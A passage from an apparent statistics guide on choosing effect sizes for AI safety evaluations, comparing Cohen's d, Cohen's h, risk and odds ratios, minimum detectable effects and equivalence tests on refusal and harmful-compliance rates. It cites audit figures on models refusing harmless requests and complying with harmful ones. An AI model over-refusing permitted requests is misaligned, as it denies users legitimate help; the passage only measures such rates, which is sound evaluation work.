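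### Removing a behaviour completely

Suppose that new training eliminates a behaviour that used to occur at a rate p. The second arm then has a rate of zero and no variance, so the formula becomes

d = p/√(p(1 − p)/2) = √(2p/(1 − p))

No improvement on that baseline can give a larger d, because the rate cannot fall below zero.

| Baseline rate of the behaviour | d if training removes it completely |
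|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.82 |

Setting d equal to each of Cohen's thresholds and solving for p gives p = d²/(2 + d²). Reducing the rate to zero therefore cannot count as a "large" effect if the baseline is below 24%, "medium" if it is below 11%, or "small" if it is below 2%. A developer who cuts the rate of harmful answers from 1% to zero has achieved less than a "small" effect, even though no larger reduction was possible.

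These ceilings apply to reductions, with equal arms and the pooled standard deviation. If the arms are unequal, the larger one gets more weight in the pooled variance, so d depends on the arm sizes as well as the rates. For a behaviour that falls from 10% to zero, MOTE's formula gives a d of 1.06 ("large") with 100 prompts for the original model and 900 for the new one, but 0.35 ("small") if the prompt counts are swapped.

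The ceiling affects published results too. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had pairs of AI agents haggle over consumer products. When they told the agents to be very unkind, uncooperative and selfish, the share of DeepSeek V3.1's negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 18% to zero. The paper doesn't report d for this result, but by the formula it would be 0.66, which counts as a "medium" effect even though the agents stopped reaching agreements entirely.

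In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26%. Llama's rate is 43 times as high, but d is only 0.48, and it would have been only 0.50 if DeepSeek had refused none. On harmful requests, Llama complied with 0.30% and DeepSeek with 29.71%, which gives a d of 0.90. The first d is labeled small, just short of medium, and the second large, but both are close to the maximum they could reach if the lower rate were zero. That maximum is greater for the harmful requests because 29.71% is higher than 11.12%.

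Some authors extend Cohen's scheme by calling any d below 0.2 negligible. Under that rule, the gap between Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate of 94.67% and Claude Opus 5's 96.34% would be negligible, because d is 0.08. Yet 5.33% of Fable 5.1's responses failed the test, a share 46% higher than Opus 5's 3.66%. Whether that difference matters depends on what the responses contained and how many people send such requests, and d measures neither.

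*DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, already labels its refusal comparisons large, medium or small and prints a dash for anything below 0.2. It uses Cohen's h, a related scale that the next section covers. Cohen's d and h often give the same label. For example, *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of students' success rates on a physics test, gives all 30 questions the same label on both scales.

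A difference below "small" can also be useful in practice. *ObjexMT* (2025) tested whether models can identify the hidden aim of a multi-turn jailbreak. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, a d of about 0.12. Using the better model would yield about one more correct answer in every 18 dialogues.

### Other standardisers have other limits

Versions of Cohen's d differ only in the standard deviation used as the divisor. Some researchers use the standard deviation of the baseline arm alone. Others use the standard deviation of all responses from both arms combined, which is √(p̄(1 − p̄)), where p̄ is the average rate. If both models answered the same prompts, researchers can also use the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. The table compares the four versions when the rate of a behaviour falls to zero.

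| Standard deviation used | 1% to 0% | 10% to 0% | 50% to 0% | 100% to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within arms, pooled | 0.14 | 0.47 | 1.41 | undefined |
| Baseline arm only | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Both arms combined | 0.14 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Paired differences | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | undefined |

At low baselines, no choice of standardiser rescues the labels. At high ones, the versions diverge.

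#### Within arms

The pooled within-arm standard deviation shrinks towards zero as one rate approaches 0% and the other 100%, so d has no upper limit. Rates of 1% and 99% give a d of 9.8, and rates of 0.1% and 99.9% give 31.6. At 0% and 100% the formula divides by zero, so d is undefined for the largest possible difference between two groups. DeVilling's watermark experiment had this result when counted by session, with refusals in all 30 watermark sessions and in none of the ten controls.

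#### Both arms combined

The combined variance includes the gap between the arms as well as the variation within them:

p̄q̄ = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)/2 + (p₁ − p₂)²/4

The divisor therefore grows with the gap, which keeps d finite. Its ceiling follows from a formula in McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*. They write the correlation between group membership and a score as the difference in means, divided by the combined standard deviation and multiplied by the square root of the product of the two groups' shares. Equal arms have shares of one-half each, so the multiplier is 1/2. For 0/1 scores, statisticians call this correlation phi, and so

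d = 2 × phi

This d is twice the correlation, which cannot exceed 1, so d cannot exceed 2. Both the factor of two and the ceiling hold only when the arms are equal in size. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *Generalized Cohen's d for Multiple Means and Polytomous Settings*, notes that the same condition applies to Cohen's f, which textbooks treat as half of d. An f of 0.26 is "medium" in the usual tables, but it corresponds to a d of 1.19 if one group holds 5% of the cases.

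The labels for phi do not match those for d. Cohen's usual thresholds for a correlation such as phi are 0.1 (small), 0.3 (medium) and 0.5 (large). McGrath and Meyer point out that with equal groups a "large" d of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37. The audit's gap in harmful compliance, 29.71% against 0.30%, has a phi of 0.41. That gap is "large" by d, "medium" by Cohen's thresholds for phi, and "relatively strong" in the scheme that *Application of standardised effect sizes to hospital discharge outcomes* uses.

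The maximum possible phi is also lower when the outcome is uncommon. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, give the example of a study that counts deaths in two equal groups. Phi can reach 1 only if everyone in one group dies and everyone in the other survives, which means half of all patients die. If the share of all patients who die, m, is below one-half, phi can be at most √(m/(1 − m)).

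Their worked example uses data from Walker's 2007 study of drivers overtaking a cyclist. About 4.7% of the drivers passed within a metre, and the cyclist wore a helmet for roughly half of the passes. Even if every close pass had occurred with the helmet on, phi would have been about 0.23, which is below the 0.3 that counts as a "medium" effect. The observed rates of close passing were 5.3% with the helmet and 4.1% without, which gives a phi of 0.03.

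#### Paired differences

For shared prompts, the scores are again +1 for a lost refusal, −1 for a gained one and 0 for no change. Suppose that k of n prompts flip and all of them are lost refusals. The scores then consist of k ones and n − k zeros, with a mean of k/n and a variance of (k/n)(1 − k/n). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

d = √(k/(n − k))

A successor that loses 6 refusals in 100 and gains none has a d of 0.25. One that loses 39 and gains none has a d of 0.7996, just below the 0.8 threshold for "large". Software that uses n − 1 to compute the variance gives slightly smaller values.

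When flips go both ways, this d depends on the number of flips, even if the rates stay the same. The developer's fall from 90% to 84% gives a d of 0.25 with six refusals lost and none gained, 0.19 with eight lost and two gained, and 0.13 with 14 lost and eight gained. The pooled version gives 0.18 in all three cases. A paper that reports d for a paired comparison needs to state which version it used so that readers can compare it with other results.

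*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits claims about models compressed to run more cheaply, uses a different standard deviation for paired scores. The formula assumes no true difference, so the variance equals the share of prompts that flip. If k of n prompts flip, all in the same direction, dividing the mean difference, k/n, by this standard deviation gives √(k/n). A d calculated this way could not exceed 1.

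#### A floor as well as a ceiling

The standard deviation of a 0/1 score is at most 0.5, so d is always at least twice the difference between the rates, except in its paired versions. A gap of 10 points is therefore at least "small", 25 points at least "medium" and 40 points "large". A small gap in percentage points can still get a low label even when it is a large proportional change, and in safety testing those changes are often the important ones.

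### A test statistic without the sample size

Multiplying the pooled d by √(n/2) gives

d × √(n/2) = (p₁ − p₂)/√((p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)/n)

The right-hand side is the difference divided by its standard error, which is the z statistic of the unpooled two-proportion test. In the developer's example, 0.179 × √50 = 1.27. The version of d that combines both arms gives the pooled z statistic in the same way. So on 0/1 data, d is a z statistic with the sample size factored out.

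This makes d useful for planning. A test has 80% power when the true difference is 2.80 standard errors, so it needs about 2 × 2.80²/d², or 15.7/d², prompts per arm. Removing a behaviour with a 1% baseline gives a d of 0.142 and requires about 780 prompts per arm, which matches the earlier formula for rare behaviours. A low d on 0/1 data means that a change is hard to detect, but Cohen's labels encourage people to read it as a sign that the change is unimportant.

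Using Cohen's labels to choose a sample size can go badly wrong. A researcher who plans for a "medium" effect (d = 0.5) needs 63 prompts per arm. If the refusal rate starts at 90%, a "medium" fall takes it to 71%, so the test would be likely to miss much smaller falls. A "medium" improvement from 90% is impossible, because even a perfect refusal rate gives a d of only 0.47.

Readers can also use the identity to check a published d. If a paper compares two rates with n responses each, d × √(n/2) is approximately the z-statistic, and its p-value should roughly match the one in the paper.

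### When averages replace single responses

The discussion above applies to d calculated from individual responses. Researchers sometimes calculate d from the averages of whole runs instead, and the result can be many times larger.

The average of m independent responses has a standard deviation of √(pq/m), so a d calculated from such averages is √m times the d for single responses. Suppose the developer tests each model many times, with 100 fresh prompts per run, and treats each run's refusal rate as one observation. The d for 90% against 84% rises from 0.18 to 1.8, even though the models' behavior hasn't changed. With 1,000 prompts per run, it is 5.7.

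Keluskar and colleagues report a d of this kind for the share of messages in which agents asked questions, disagreed or made suggestions instead of accepting a teammate's contribution. For teams of GPT-4o agents working on code, the hostile personality raised that share from 44% to 93%. The reported d is 12.39 (negative in the paper, which subtracts in the other order). Dividing the 49-point gap by 12.39 gives a standard deviation of only about 4 points between runs. If d is calculated from individual messages instead, the same two rates give about 1.2.

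Both numbers are correct. The run-level d of 12.39 means that one run is enough to tell which personality the agents had. A single message, with a d of 1.2, is much weaker evidence. But Cohen's labels can't apply to the run-level d, because longer runs would increase it. The run-level d also depends on how consistent the runs are, as well as on the size of the change. Claude Sonnet 4's share rose by 16 points, a third of GPT-4o's rise, but its d of 1.17 is less than a tenth of GPT-4o's, mostly because Claude's runs varied more.

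*DACE* (2026), a safety training method that pits an attacking model against a defending one, reports a similar ratio. Its main safety gains are one to two orders of magnitude larger than the standard deviation over three training runs. This is good evidence that the gains did not come from a lucky run, but it would be misleading as a measure of their size, since it amounts to a d of ten or more. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If results follow a normal curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the observed one to six times as large.

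Dwivedi and Soni (2026) report an even stranger value in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*. They asked language models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, from 0.525 to 0.866, and the paper reports a d of 10.98. They ran each model once on each version of the prompt, at temperature zero, so this d is not an average over runs. The paper's formula uses the variance of scores for individual articles. If we treat F1 as the share of articles sorted correctly, that formula gives a d of about 0.8.

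Dwivedi and Soni attribute the value to near-zero variance without examples, where they say the model failed very consistently. That cannot be the reason, because a model that is right about half the time has nearly the largest variance possible for a 0/1 score. Even if the variance without examples had been zero, the variance of the scores with two examples would have kept d below about 1.4.

A d of 10.98 requires a divisor of about 0.031. The paper's bootstrap intervals imply standard errors of 0.033 and 0.023 for the two F1 scores, so the calculation probably used standard errors instead of standard deviations. In that case, the reported d would double if the test had four times as many articles.

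The paper's other results support this explanation. For GPT-4o-mini, it reports a gain from 0.845 to 0.897, with a p-value of 0.12 and a d of 2.14, which is "very large" on its scale. With 200 articles per condition, a d of 2.14 implies a z statistic of 21, which is incompatible with a p-value near 0.12. When d is calculated from single articles, it is 0.16 and z is 1.6, which gives a p-value of 0.12.

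The paper does warn readers not to take the 10.98 as precise, because d assumes normally distributed outcomes. But the smaller values are inflated in the same way, and a reader might well accept a d of 2.14 or 1.70 even though those gains were not statistically significant.

### Is a common scale worth having?

The main argument for using d on 0/1 data is that it puts different kinds of outcome on one scale. Safety researchers might record refusals as yes or no, rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 10, and want to know which changed more. The documentation for MOTE describes its d for proportions as "directly comparable" to the package's other d-type effect sizes.

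Cohen's d on 0/1 outcomes depends on the baseline rate, so equal values need not describe equal changes. Suppose a model rates the harmfulness of each request internally and refuses if the rating exceeds a threshold. The ratings follow a normal curve, and fine-tuning lowers all of them by half a standard deviation. For the ratings, d is 0.5 wherever the threshold lies. For refusals, d is 0.40 if the original model refused half of the requests, 0.33 if it refused 90% and 0.16 if it refused 99%. The same change is therefore close to "medium" (0.5) on one set of prompts and below "small" (0.2) on another.

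The same d can also correspond to different amounts of overlap between two groups, depending on how the outcomes are distributed. One way to measure overlap is the chance that a random score from one group exceeds a random score from the other, with ties counted as half. For two normal curves with a d of 0.47, that chance is 63%. For a behaviour that falls from 10% to zero, d is also 0.47, but the chance is 55% because most pairs are ties.

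Cohen's d works better when the question is only whether two groups are roughly alike. Before medical researchers compare treated and untreated patients, they use this standardised difference to check that the groups were similar beforehand, both on measurements such as age and on yes-or-no facts such as smoking. Austin (2009), in *Using the Standardized Difference to Compare the Prevalence of a Binary Variable*, found that a value of 0.1 on a yes-or-no variable is equivalent to a phi of 0.05, which he considers negligible. Using one cut-off for dozens of variables is convenient, and researchers doing this check don't treat the value as a measure of harm. However, the check can miss differences in rare conditions. A disease that affects 0.4% of one group and nobody in the other has a standardised difference of 0.09, which would pass a cut-off of 0.1.

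When rates are between about 20% and 80%, the standard deviation of a 0/1 score stays between 0.4 and 0.5, so d is roughly 2 to 2.5 times the difference in rates. In that range, d is not very misleading, but it adds little to the percentages. Most refusal rates on harmful prompts fall outside that range, where d depends heavily on the baseline.

A study with both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes can use a different effect size for each. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which tests whether language models can control their own internal representations, reports Cohen's d for a continuous measure of those representations and Cohen's h for proportions in the models' yes-or-no self-reports.

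## Which effect size suits a difference between two rates?

Suppose fine-tuning raises one model's rate of harmful compliance from 1% to 5%, and another's from 48% to 52%. Both rates rise by 4 percentage points, but the first model now helps with five times as many harmful requests as before, while the second helps with only about 8% more. How different the two changes look depends on which effect size is used.

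| Measure | 1% to 5% | 48% to 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 4 points | 4 points |
| Risk ratio | 5.0 | 1.08 |
| Odds ratio | 5.2 | 1.17 |
| Cohen's d on the 0/1 scores | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Cohen's h | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| d from the odds ratio (divisor 1.65) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| d from the odds ratio (divisor π/√3) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| d from the probit | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The first change is "small" by Cohen's labels if d is calculated from the 0/1 scores and "large" if it is calculated from the odds ratio. Both calculations are correct, but the d from the scores describes the gap between the scores a judge recorded, while the d from the odds ratio estimates a gap on some continuous trait that nobody measured.

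### Cohen's h

The chance error in a rate depends on the rate itself, which makes it awkward to use one scale for all differences. Cohen (1988), in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that the chance error is about the same size at every rate.

A small error in p becomes, on a transformed scale, that error times the slope of the transformation. To cancel the part of the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) that depends on p, the slope has to be 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the function with that slope is

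a(p) = 2 × arcsin(√p)

with angles in radians. The standard error of a(p) is then about 1/√n at any rate. Cohen's h is the difference between two transformed rates:

h = a(p₁) − a(p₂)

Since a(p) runs from 0 to π, h runs from −π to π. For the developer's fall from 90% to 84%, h is 0.18, the same as d.

Differences with the same h are meant to be equally easy to detect. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fall in accuracy from 100% to 80%, which has the same h as a fall from 80% to 36%. In the opening example, the full formula gives about 285 prompts per arm to detect the change from 1% to 5%, and about 2,450 for the change from 48% to 52%. The formula for h gives 250 and 2,450.

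For two independent arms, this leads to the formula that served earlier to correct a published power analysis:

MDE in h = 2.80 × √(2/n)

This formula has no baseline term, which makes h attractive for planning. This let Cohen print one set of power tables that covers every pair of rates. The R function that Champely documents in *pwr.2p.test* takes any three of h, n, power and significance level and solves for the fourth.

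Converting h to percentage points still requires a baseline rate. With 100 prompts per arm, the MDE is an h of 0.396. A baseline refusal rate of 90% has a transformed value of 2.498. Subtracting 0.396 gives 2.102, and reversing the transformation with p = sin²(a/2) gives 75.3%, a fall of 14.7 points. Adding 0.396 instead gives 98.5%, a rise of 8.5 points. The full two-proportion formula gave a fall of 15.0 points and a rise of 9.0.

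The same h converts to a different number of percentage points for a rise than for a fall, so a single figure in points can mislead. Goel and Gurevych list an MDE of 11.7 points for their privacy test, which is the rise from 65% that matches their h of 0.259. A defence against leaks should produce a fall, which for the same h is 12.7 points. Their h is also too small by a factor of √2.

Planning in h also makes it easy to lose track of whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which measures how often one model defers to another, plans for 50 trials per condition and 80% power to detect an h of 0.5 or more. With 50 trials per condition, a two-sided test has an MDE of 0.56 and about 71% power at 0.5. A one-sided test matches the planned figure of 0.5 almost exactly. The study ended up with about 500 trials per condition, so the discrepancy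 probably did no harm, but readers have to work out which test was planned.

### Where h breaks down

The derivation assumed that the slope of a(p) hardly changes over the range of likely results. The slope grows without limit as p approaches 0%, so the approximation fails when one arm has almost no harmful answers.

If one model gives two harmful answers in 100 and another gives none in 100, the observed h is 0.284. The significance threshold on this scale is 1.96 × √(2/100), or 0.277, so the difference would be significant in a test based on h. But Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.50 for the same data.

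The same fault makes the h formula give sample sizes that are too small for rates near 0% or 100%. Reducing a behaviour from 1% to 0% has an h of 0.20, for which the formula gives 392 prompts per arm. The earlier formula for rare behaviours gives about 780, and with 392, Fisher's test has only about 20% power. Likewise, for an improvement from 98% to 100%, the h formula gives 195 prompts per arm, while the full formula gives 388. So h is convenient for planning tests of middling rates, where the ordinary formula is almost as easy to use, but it is a poor tool for the rates that safety testers care about most.

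When h is used to describe the size of a reduction, a low baseline limits how large its value can be, as it does for d, though the limit is higher for h. Removing a behaviour completely cannot count as "large" on h if the baseline is below 15%, "medium" if it is below 6%, or "small" if it is below 1%. The corresponding baselines for d were 24%, 11% and 2%.

*The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* prefers h because d inflated the effect sizes for success rates in its checks. That holds for large gaps. Goel and Gurevych's least and most leaky agents, at 14% and 98%, differ by an h of 2.1 and a d of 3.2. For small gaps between rates near zero, h is larger than d.

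### DeflectBench's refusal rates in h

*DeflectBench* illustrates h with real refusals. Kanke asked four models to deflect 80 claims with a named fallacy and varied the framing of the request. In the comparisons below, each model gave about 1,200 responses per framing.

| Model and change of framing | Refusal rate | Change | h | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain request to political campaign | 32.8% to 100% | 67.2 points | 1.92 | large |
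| Claude Opus 4.7, plain request to debate coach | 37.6% to 0.6% | −37.0 points | 1.17 | large |
| Claude Opus 4.7, plain request to stated manipulation | 37.6% to 66.2% | 28.6 points | 0.58 | medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, plain request to stated manipulation | 0% to 1.1% | 1.1 points | 0.21 | small |

In the last row, DeepSeek refused about 13 of 1,200 requests when the user announced an intention to manipulate an opponent, and none when the user didn't. That difference gives an h of 0.21, about the same as a rise from 50% to 60%. The benchmark's text describes the result as no meaningful change. This seems the better judgement because the model still complied with 99% of the openly manipulative requests, which the label alone doesn't show.

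The labels aren't even stable between papers. An h of 0.5 is "medium" in *DeflectBench* and "high" in the physics study.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

A risk ratio divides one rate by the other. It is the natural way to describe rare harm, because readers can understand "five times as many harmful answers" without statistical training. But the ratio depends on which outcome we count. If harmful compliance rises from 1% to 5%, the ratio is 5, but counting the same change as a fall in refusals from 99% to 95% gives a ratio of 0.96. Anyone reporting a ratio should use the harmful outcome and name it.

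An odds ratio uses odds, p/(1 − p), in place of rates:

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]/[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

Swapping the outcomes only inverts the odds ratio, so 5.2 for compliance becomes 1/5.2 for refusal. An odds ratio also never gives an impossible rate. If a model starts at 30% compliance, an odds ratio of 5.2 would take it to 69%, whereas a risk ratio of 5 would take it to 150%. These properties make odds ratios convenient for logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds and can adjust for variables such as topic and language.

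The odds ratio and the risk ratio nearly agree when both rates are low, because 1 − p is then close to 1. They diverge when the outcome is common, and people tend to read an odds ratio as if it were a risk ratio. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of political censorship in language models, avoids this problem by converting its estimates to predicted probabilities. For the Chinese models it tested, the predicted refusal rate is about 80% for a prompt about China, versus roughly 22% for a prompt about another country or none. The risk ratio is 3.6 and the odds ratio is 14, so describing prompts about China as "14 times as likely" to be refused would overstate the risk ratio by a factor of about four. The paper gives its log-odds estimates in an appendix for readers who want to check the model.

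Ratios reveal differences that would look trivial in percentage points. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality across prompting languages, found 790 refusals among roughly 74,000 responses. Models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one. If the two sides had equal numbers of prompts, the rates were about 1.6% and 0.55%, a difference of 1 percentage point and an h of 0.10. The ratio shows the imbalance much more clearly than either of those measures. The ratio needs the counts beside it, however, because three of the 11 models account for 84% of the refusals, so the pooled ratio mostly describes those three.

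A ratio of small counts is very uncertain. The slope of the logarithm of p is 1/p, so by the same argument as for h, the standard error of a log risk ratio is

√((1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂))

The risk ratio is imprecise when there are few harmful answers. Its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 42 for five harmful answers in 100 against one in 100, and from 2.6 to 9.8 for 50 in 1,000 against 10 in 1,000. The ratio is undefined if the baseline arm has no harmful answers. Ackerman and colleagues raise this objection to the performance drop rate, which measures the fractional loss in a model's accuracy when someone rewords a question. They add that a fractional measure gives a change and its reverse different sizes. Going from 10% to 80% is a rise of 700%, but going back is a fall of 87.5%. Cohen's h has a size of 1.57 for both changes.

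### Turning an odds ratio into d

Researchers usually convert an odds ratio into a d so that a meta-analysis can combine studies that measured the same thing differently, some on a continuous scale and others as yes or no.

The conversions assume that each yes-or-no outcome reflects an underlying continuous trait, such as the harmfulness ratings in the previous section's threshold example. They use only the two refusal rates to estimate how far those ratings shifted, in standard deviations.

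If the ratings follow a logistic curve with mean μ and scale s, and the threshold is t, the log odds of refusal are (μ − t)/s. Subtracting one model's log odds from the other's removes t and leaves the shift in means divided by s. The standard deviation of a logistic curve is sπ/√3, so

d = log odds ratio/(π/√3) = log odds ratio/1.81

If the ratings follow a normal curve, the exact conversion uses the probit, which turns a rate into the number of standard deviations that cuts off that share of the curve. The threshold cancels again, and d is the difference between the two probits. Dividing the log odds ratio by 1.65 approximates this, because log odds are about 1.6 to 1.7 times the probit over most of the range.

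Sánchez-Meca, Marín-Martínez and Chacón-Moscoso (2003), in *Effect-Size Indices for Dichotomized Outcomes in Meta-Analysis*, compared seven indices for estimating the true standardised difference from a two-by-two table. One standardised the difference in rates, two started from phi, one used the arcsine transformation, two divided the log odds ratio by the constants above, and one used the probit. The researchers simulated pairs of groups with a known difference on a continuous score, from both normal and non-normal distributions, then cut the scores into two categories and calculated each index from the resulting counts. The probit index and the log odds ratio divided by 1.65 performed well. The standardised difference in rates and the arcsine index underestimated the true difference.

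A calculation without any sampling error shows why. Suppose the ratings are normal and the true shift is 0.5.

| Index | 50% to 30.9% | 90% to 78.3% | 99% to 96.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d on the 0/1 scores | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Cohen's h | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Log odds ratio/1.81 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Log odds ratio/1.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Probit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The indices in the first two rows shrink as the baseline becomes more extreme because they are on the scale of the observed scores. The 1.65 conversion works well for mid-range baselines and reasonably well at 90%, but at 99% it overstates the shift by half. The good result in the simulation therefore doesn't apply to a model that refuses nearly everything.

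The probit row is exact only because the example assumes a normal curve. If the ratings followed a logistic curve, dividing by 1.81 would be exact and the probit would be wrong. Two refusal rates can't show which curve is right, since any curve can be shifted to pass through them. The choice of conversion hardly matters for the change from 48% to 52%, where all three give values between 0.09 and 0.10, but for the change from 1% to 5% the values range from 0.68 to 1.00.

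### Does refusal work like a threshold?

Some evidence in *DeflectBench* fits the threshold picture. Kanke sampled every combination of claim and prompt five times, and for GPT-5.5 all five responses agreed in about 92% of combinations. We would expect such agreement if most requests lay clearly on one side of the threshold.

But the conversion also assumes that fine-tuning, or a change of framing, moves all requests by the same amount, and the evidence here is against that. When the user stated an intention to manipulate an opponent, Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 89.5% for requests for a red herring but fell from 14.8% to 9.0% for requests for whataboutism. On the probit scale, the first change is 3.4 standard deviations towards refusal and the second is 0.3 away from it. Averaged over the benchmark's three fallacies, the refusal rate rose from 37.6% to 66.2%, which gives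 a probit d of 0.73 and describes neither the red herring result nor the whataboutism result.

Models also refuse for more than one reason. Claude declined some requests because the claim wasn't a criticism, so whataboutism couldn't apply, and others because the claim was true. Neither reason concerns how harmful the request is. Kanke concludes that the four models' behaviour can't be captured by a single scale of compliance, since a model can comply and still label the fallacy as a fallacy.

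Converting to d for a mixed set of harmful requests therefore relies on an assumption that probably fails, and that assumption affects the answer most when harm is rare. A threshold could still exist within a narrow set of similar prompts.

### What to report

The difference in percentage points should come first, with its interval and the counts behind it, because its meaning is direct. A rise of 4 points means four more harmful answers per 100 requests like those in the test, whether the baseline was 1% or 48%. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali, is a good model. It defines the gap as one refusal rate minus the other, gives a paired bootstrap interval, and tests the discordant pairs with McNemar's exact test. It uses Wilson intervals for the two refusal rates of exactly 100%, where the bootstrap interval has zero width.

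A difference in percentage points depends heavily on how hard the prompts are, so it shouldn't be reported alone. Test sets usually contain far more harmful requests than ordinary traffic does. If harmful answers are 100 times rarer in deployment, a difference of 4 points in the test may shrink to 0.04 points, while a risk ratio of 5 might stay about the same. Whether the ratio holds has to be tested, because fine-tuning could weaken refusals only on the hardest prompts. Still, when the harmful outcome occurs in less than about 10% of responses, a paper should report the risk ratio and its interval beside the difference, so that readers don't have to work out the ratio themselves.

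The report on the developer's model would show that refusals fell from 90 of 100 to 84 of 100, a drop of 6 points (95% interval: a drop of 15.3 to a rise of 3.3), and that harmful compliance was 1.6 times as high (0.8 to 3.4). If both models answered the same prompts, the report should also give the number of refusals lost and the number gained, and the interval should be calculated using those counts.

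An odds ratio is worth reporting when it comes from a regression, along with the predicted rates it implies. A planner can use h when neither rate is close to 0% or 100%, provided the final MDE is given in percentage points and for the direction that matters. Only meta-analysts who must combine yes-or-no outcomes with continuous ones need to convert an odds ratio to d, and they should name the conversion and check whether another one changes the conclusion. If a paper gives both rates and both sample sizes, readers can calculate any of these measures for independent arms, but they can't recover the rates from a d, an h or an odds ratio alone.

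## What can a non-significant safety result rule out?

After a non-significant comparison of two refusal rates, the limit on how much worse the new model could be is the exclusion bound, the largest fall still compatible with the data. It is the far end of the confidence interval, which equals the observed fall plus 1.96 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) does not give this limit, because it describes what the design was likely to detect and is about 2.80 standard errors whatever the test finds.

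### One design, several bounds

Suppose the developer tests the original model and its successor on 200 separate harmful prompts each. At a baseline refusal rate of 90%, the smallest detectable fall is about 10 percentage points. The original refuses 180 prompts. The table shows four possible results for the successor.

| Successor refuses | Observed fall | p-value | 95% interval for the true fall |
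|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 points | 1.00 | −5.9 to 5.9 |
| 176 | 2 points | 0.52 | −4.1 to 8.1 |
| 169 | 5.5 points | 0.10 | −1.0 to 12.0 |
| 167 | 6.5 points | 0.055 | −0.1 to 13.1 |

None of these results is significant in a two-sided test, and all have the same MDE. With 176 refusals, the data exclude falls beyond about 8 points, a tighter limit than the MDE suggests. With 169, a fall of 12 points is still compatible with the data, although a one-sided test for a fall would just have reached significance (p = 0.0496). The interval excludes a 10-point fall only if the successor refuses at least 173 prompts. So a non-significant result from a test with an MDE of 10 points does not by itself rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

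If a test has 80% power to detect a 10-point fall, a developer who takes every non-significant result as proof of a smaller fall will wrongly clear 20% of models whose rate fell by exactly 10 points. If the developer instead clears a model only when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the fall is below 10 points, that error rate drops to 2.5%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports both numbers for its null results. The paper studies what happens when a research pipeline switches to a newer version of the AI judge that scores its proposals, and whether extra information narrows the gap between the two versions' scores. The effects below are in standard deviations of the scores.

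| Possible influence on the gap | Estimate | MDE | Smallest effect excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving both versions the same facts | 0.060 | 0.142 | 0.143 |
| The content of those facts, apart from their format | −0.088 | 0.144 | 0.174 |
| Listing a proposal's defects (replication on a third model family) | −0.082 | 0.588 | 0.427 |

The first two rows have almost the same MDE, but the second has a wider bound because its estimate is further from zero. In the third row, the bound is well below the MDE because the estimate is less than half a standard error from zero, but the bound is still too wide to support a claim of no effect. Zhang and Yang say in an appendix that readers should treat that result as inconclusive, although their main text calls it a null.

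### Power worked out afterwards

After a null result, a reviewer may ask how much power the study had. One common reply is to treat the observed difference as the true one and calculate the chance of detecting it. This gives 38% power for the result with 169 refusals and 10% for the result with 176.

*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains why observed power adds nothing to the p-value. Both depend only on the z statistic. Ignoring the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, observed power is the share of a standard normal curve below z − 1.96. A result with p = 0.05 therefore always has an observed power of about 50%, and every non-significant result has less, so reporting that a non-significant study had low observed power only repeats that it was non-significant.

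Observed power can also mislead. A null result is more convincing if the study had more power against an effect chosen in advance, but applying the same rule to observed power favours the wrong result. By that rule, 169 refusals (38% observed power) would be better evidence of unchanged safety than 176 refusals (10%), although 169 is the larger fall.

The same caution applies to the 24% power in the opening example, where the assumed fall matched the observed one. That figure is informative about the design if the developer had a reason to care about a 6-point fall before seeing the 84 refusals, but it is useless for interpreting the result. Once the data are in, the confidence interval shows more directly than any power calculation which falls the result can rule out.

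### Testing for equivalence

To show that two models are about equally safe, we have to start by assuming that they are not. An equivalence test assumes that the difference between them is at least as large as a stated margin, rather than zero, and we then need evidence that the difference is smaller.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* applies this to claims that a compressed model is "near-lossless". A small enough evaluation cannot detect any loss, so a developer could support the claim by testing less. The audit's registered plan therefore prohibited interpreting a non-significant difference as equivalence.

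The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. Call the margin m and the observed fall d, and test each side at the 5% level:

- To reject a true fall of m or more, d must lie at least 1.645 standard errors below m.
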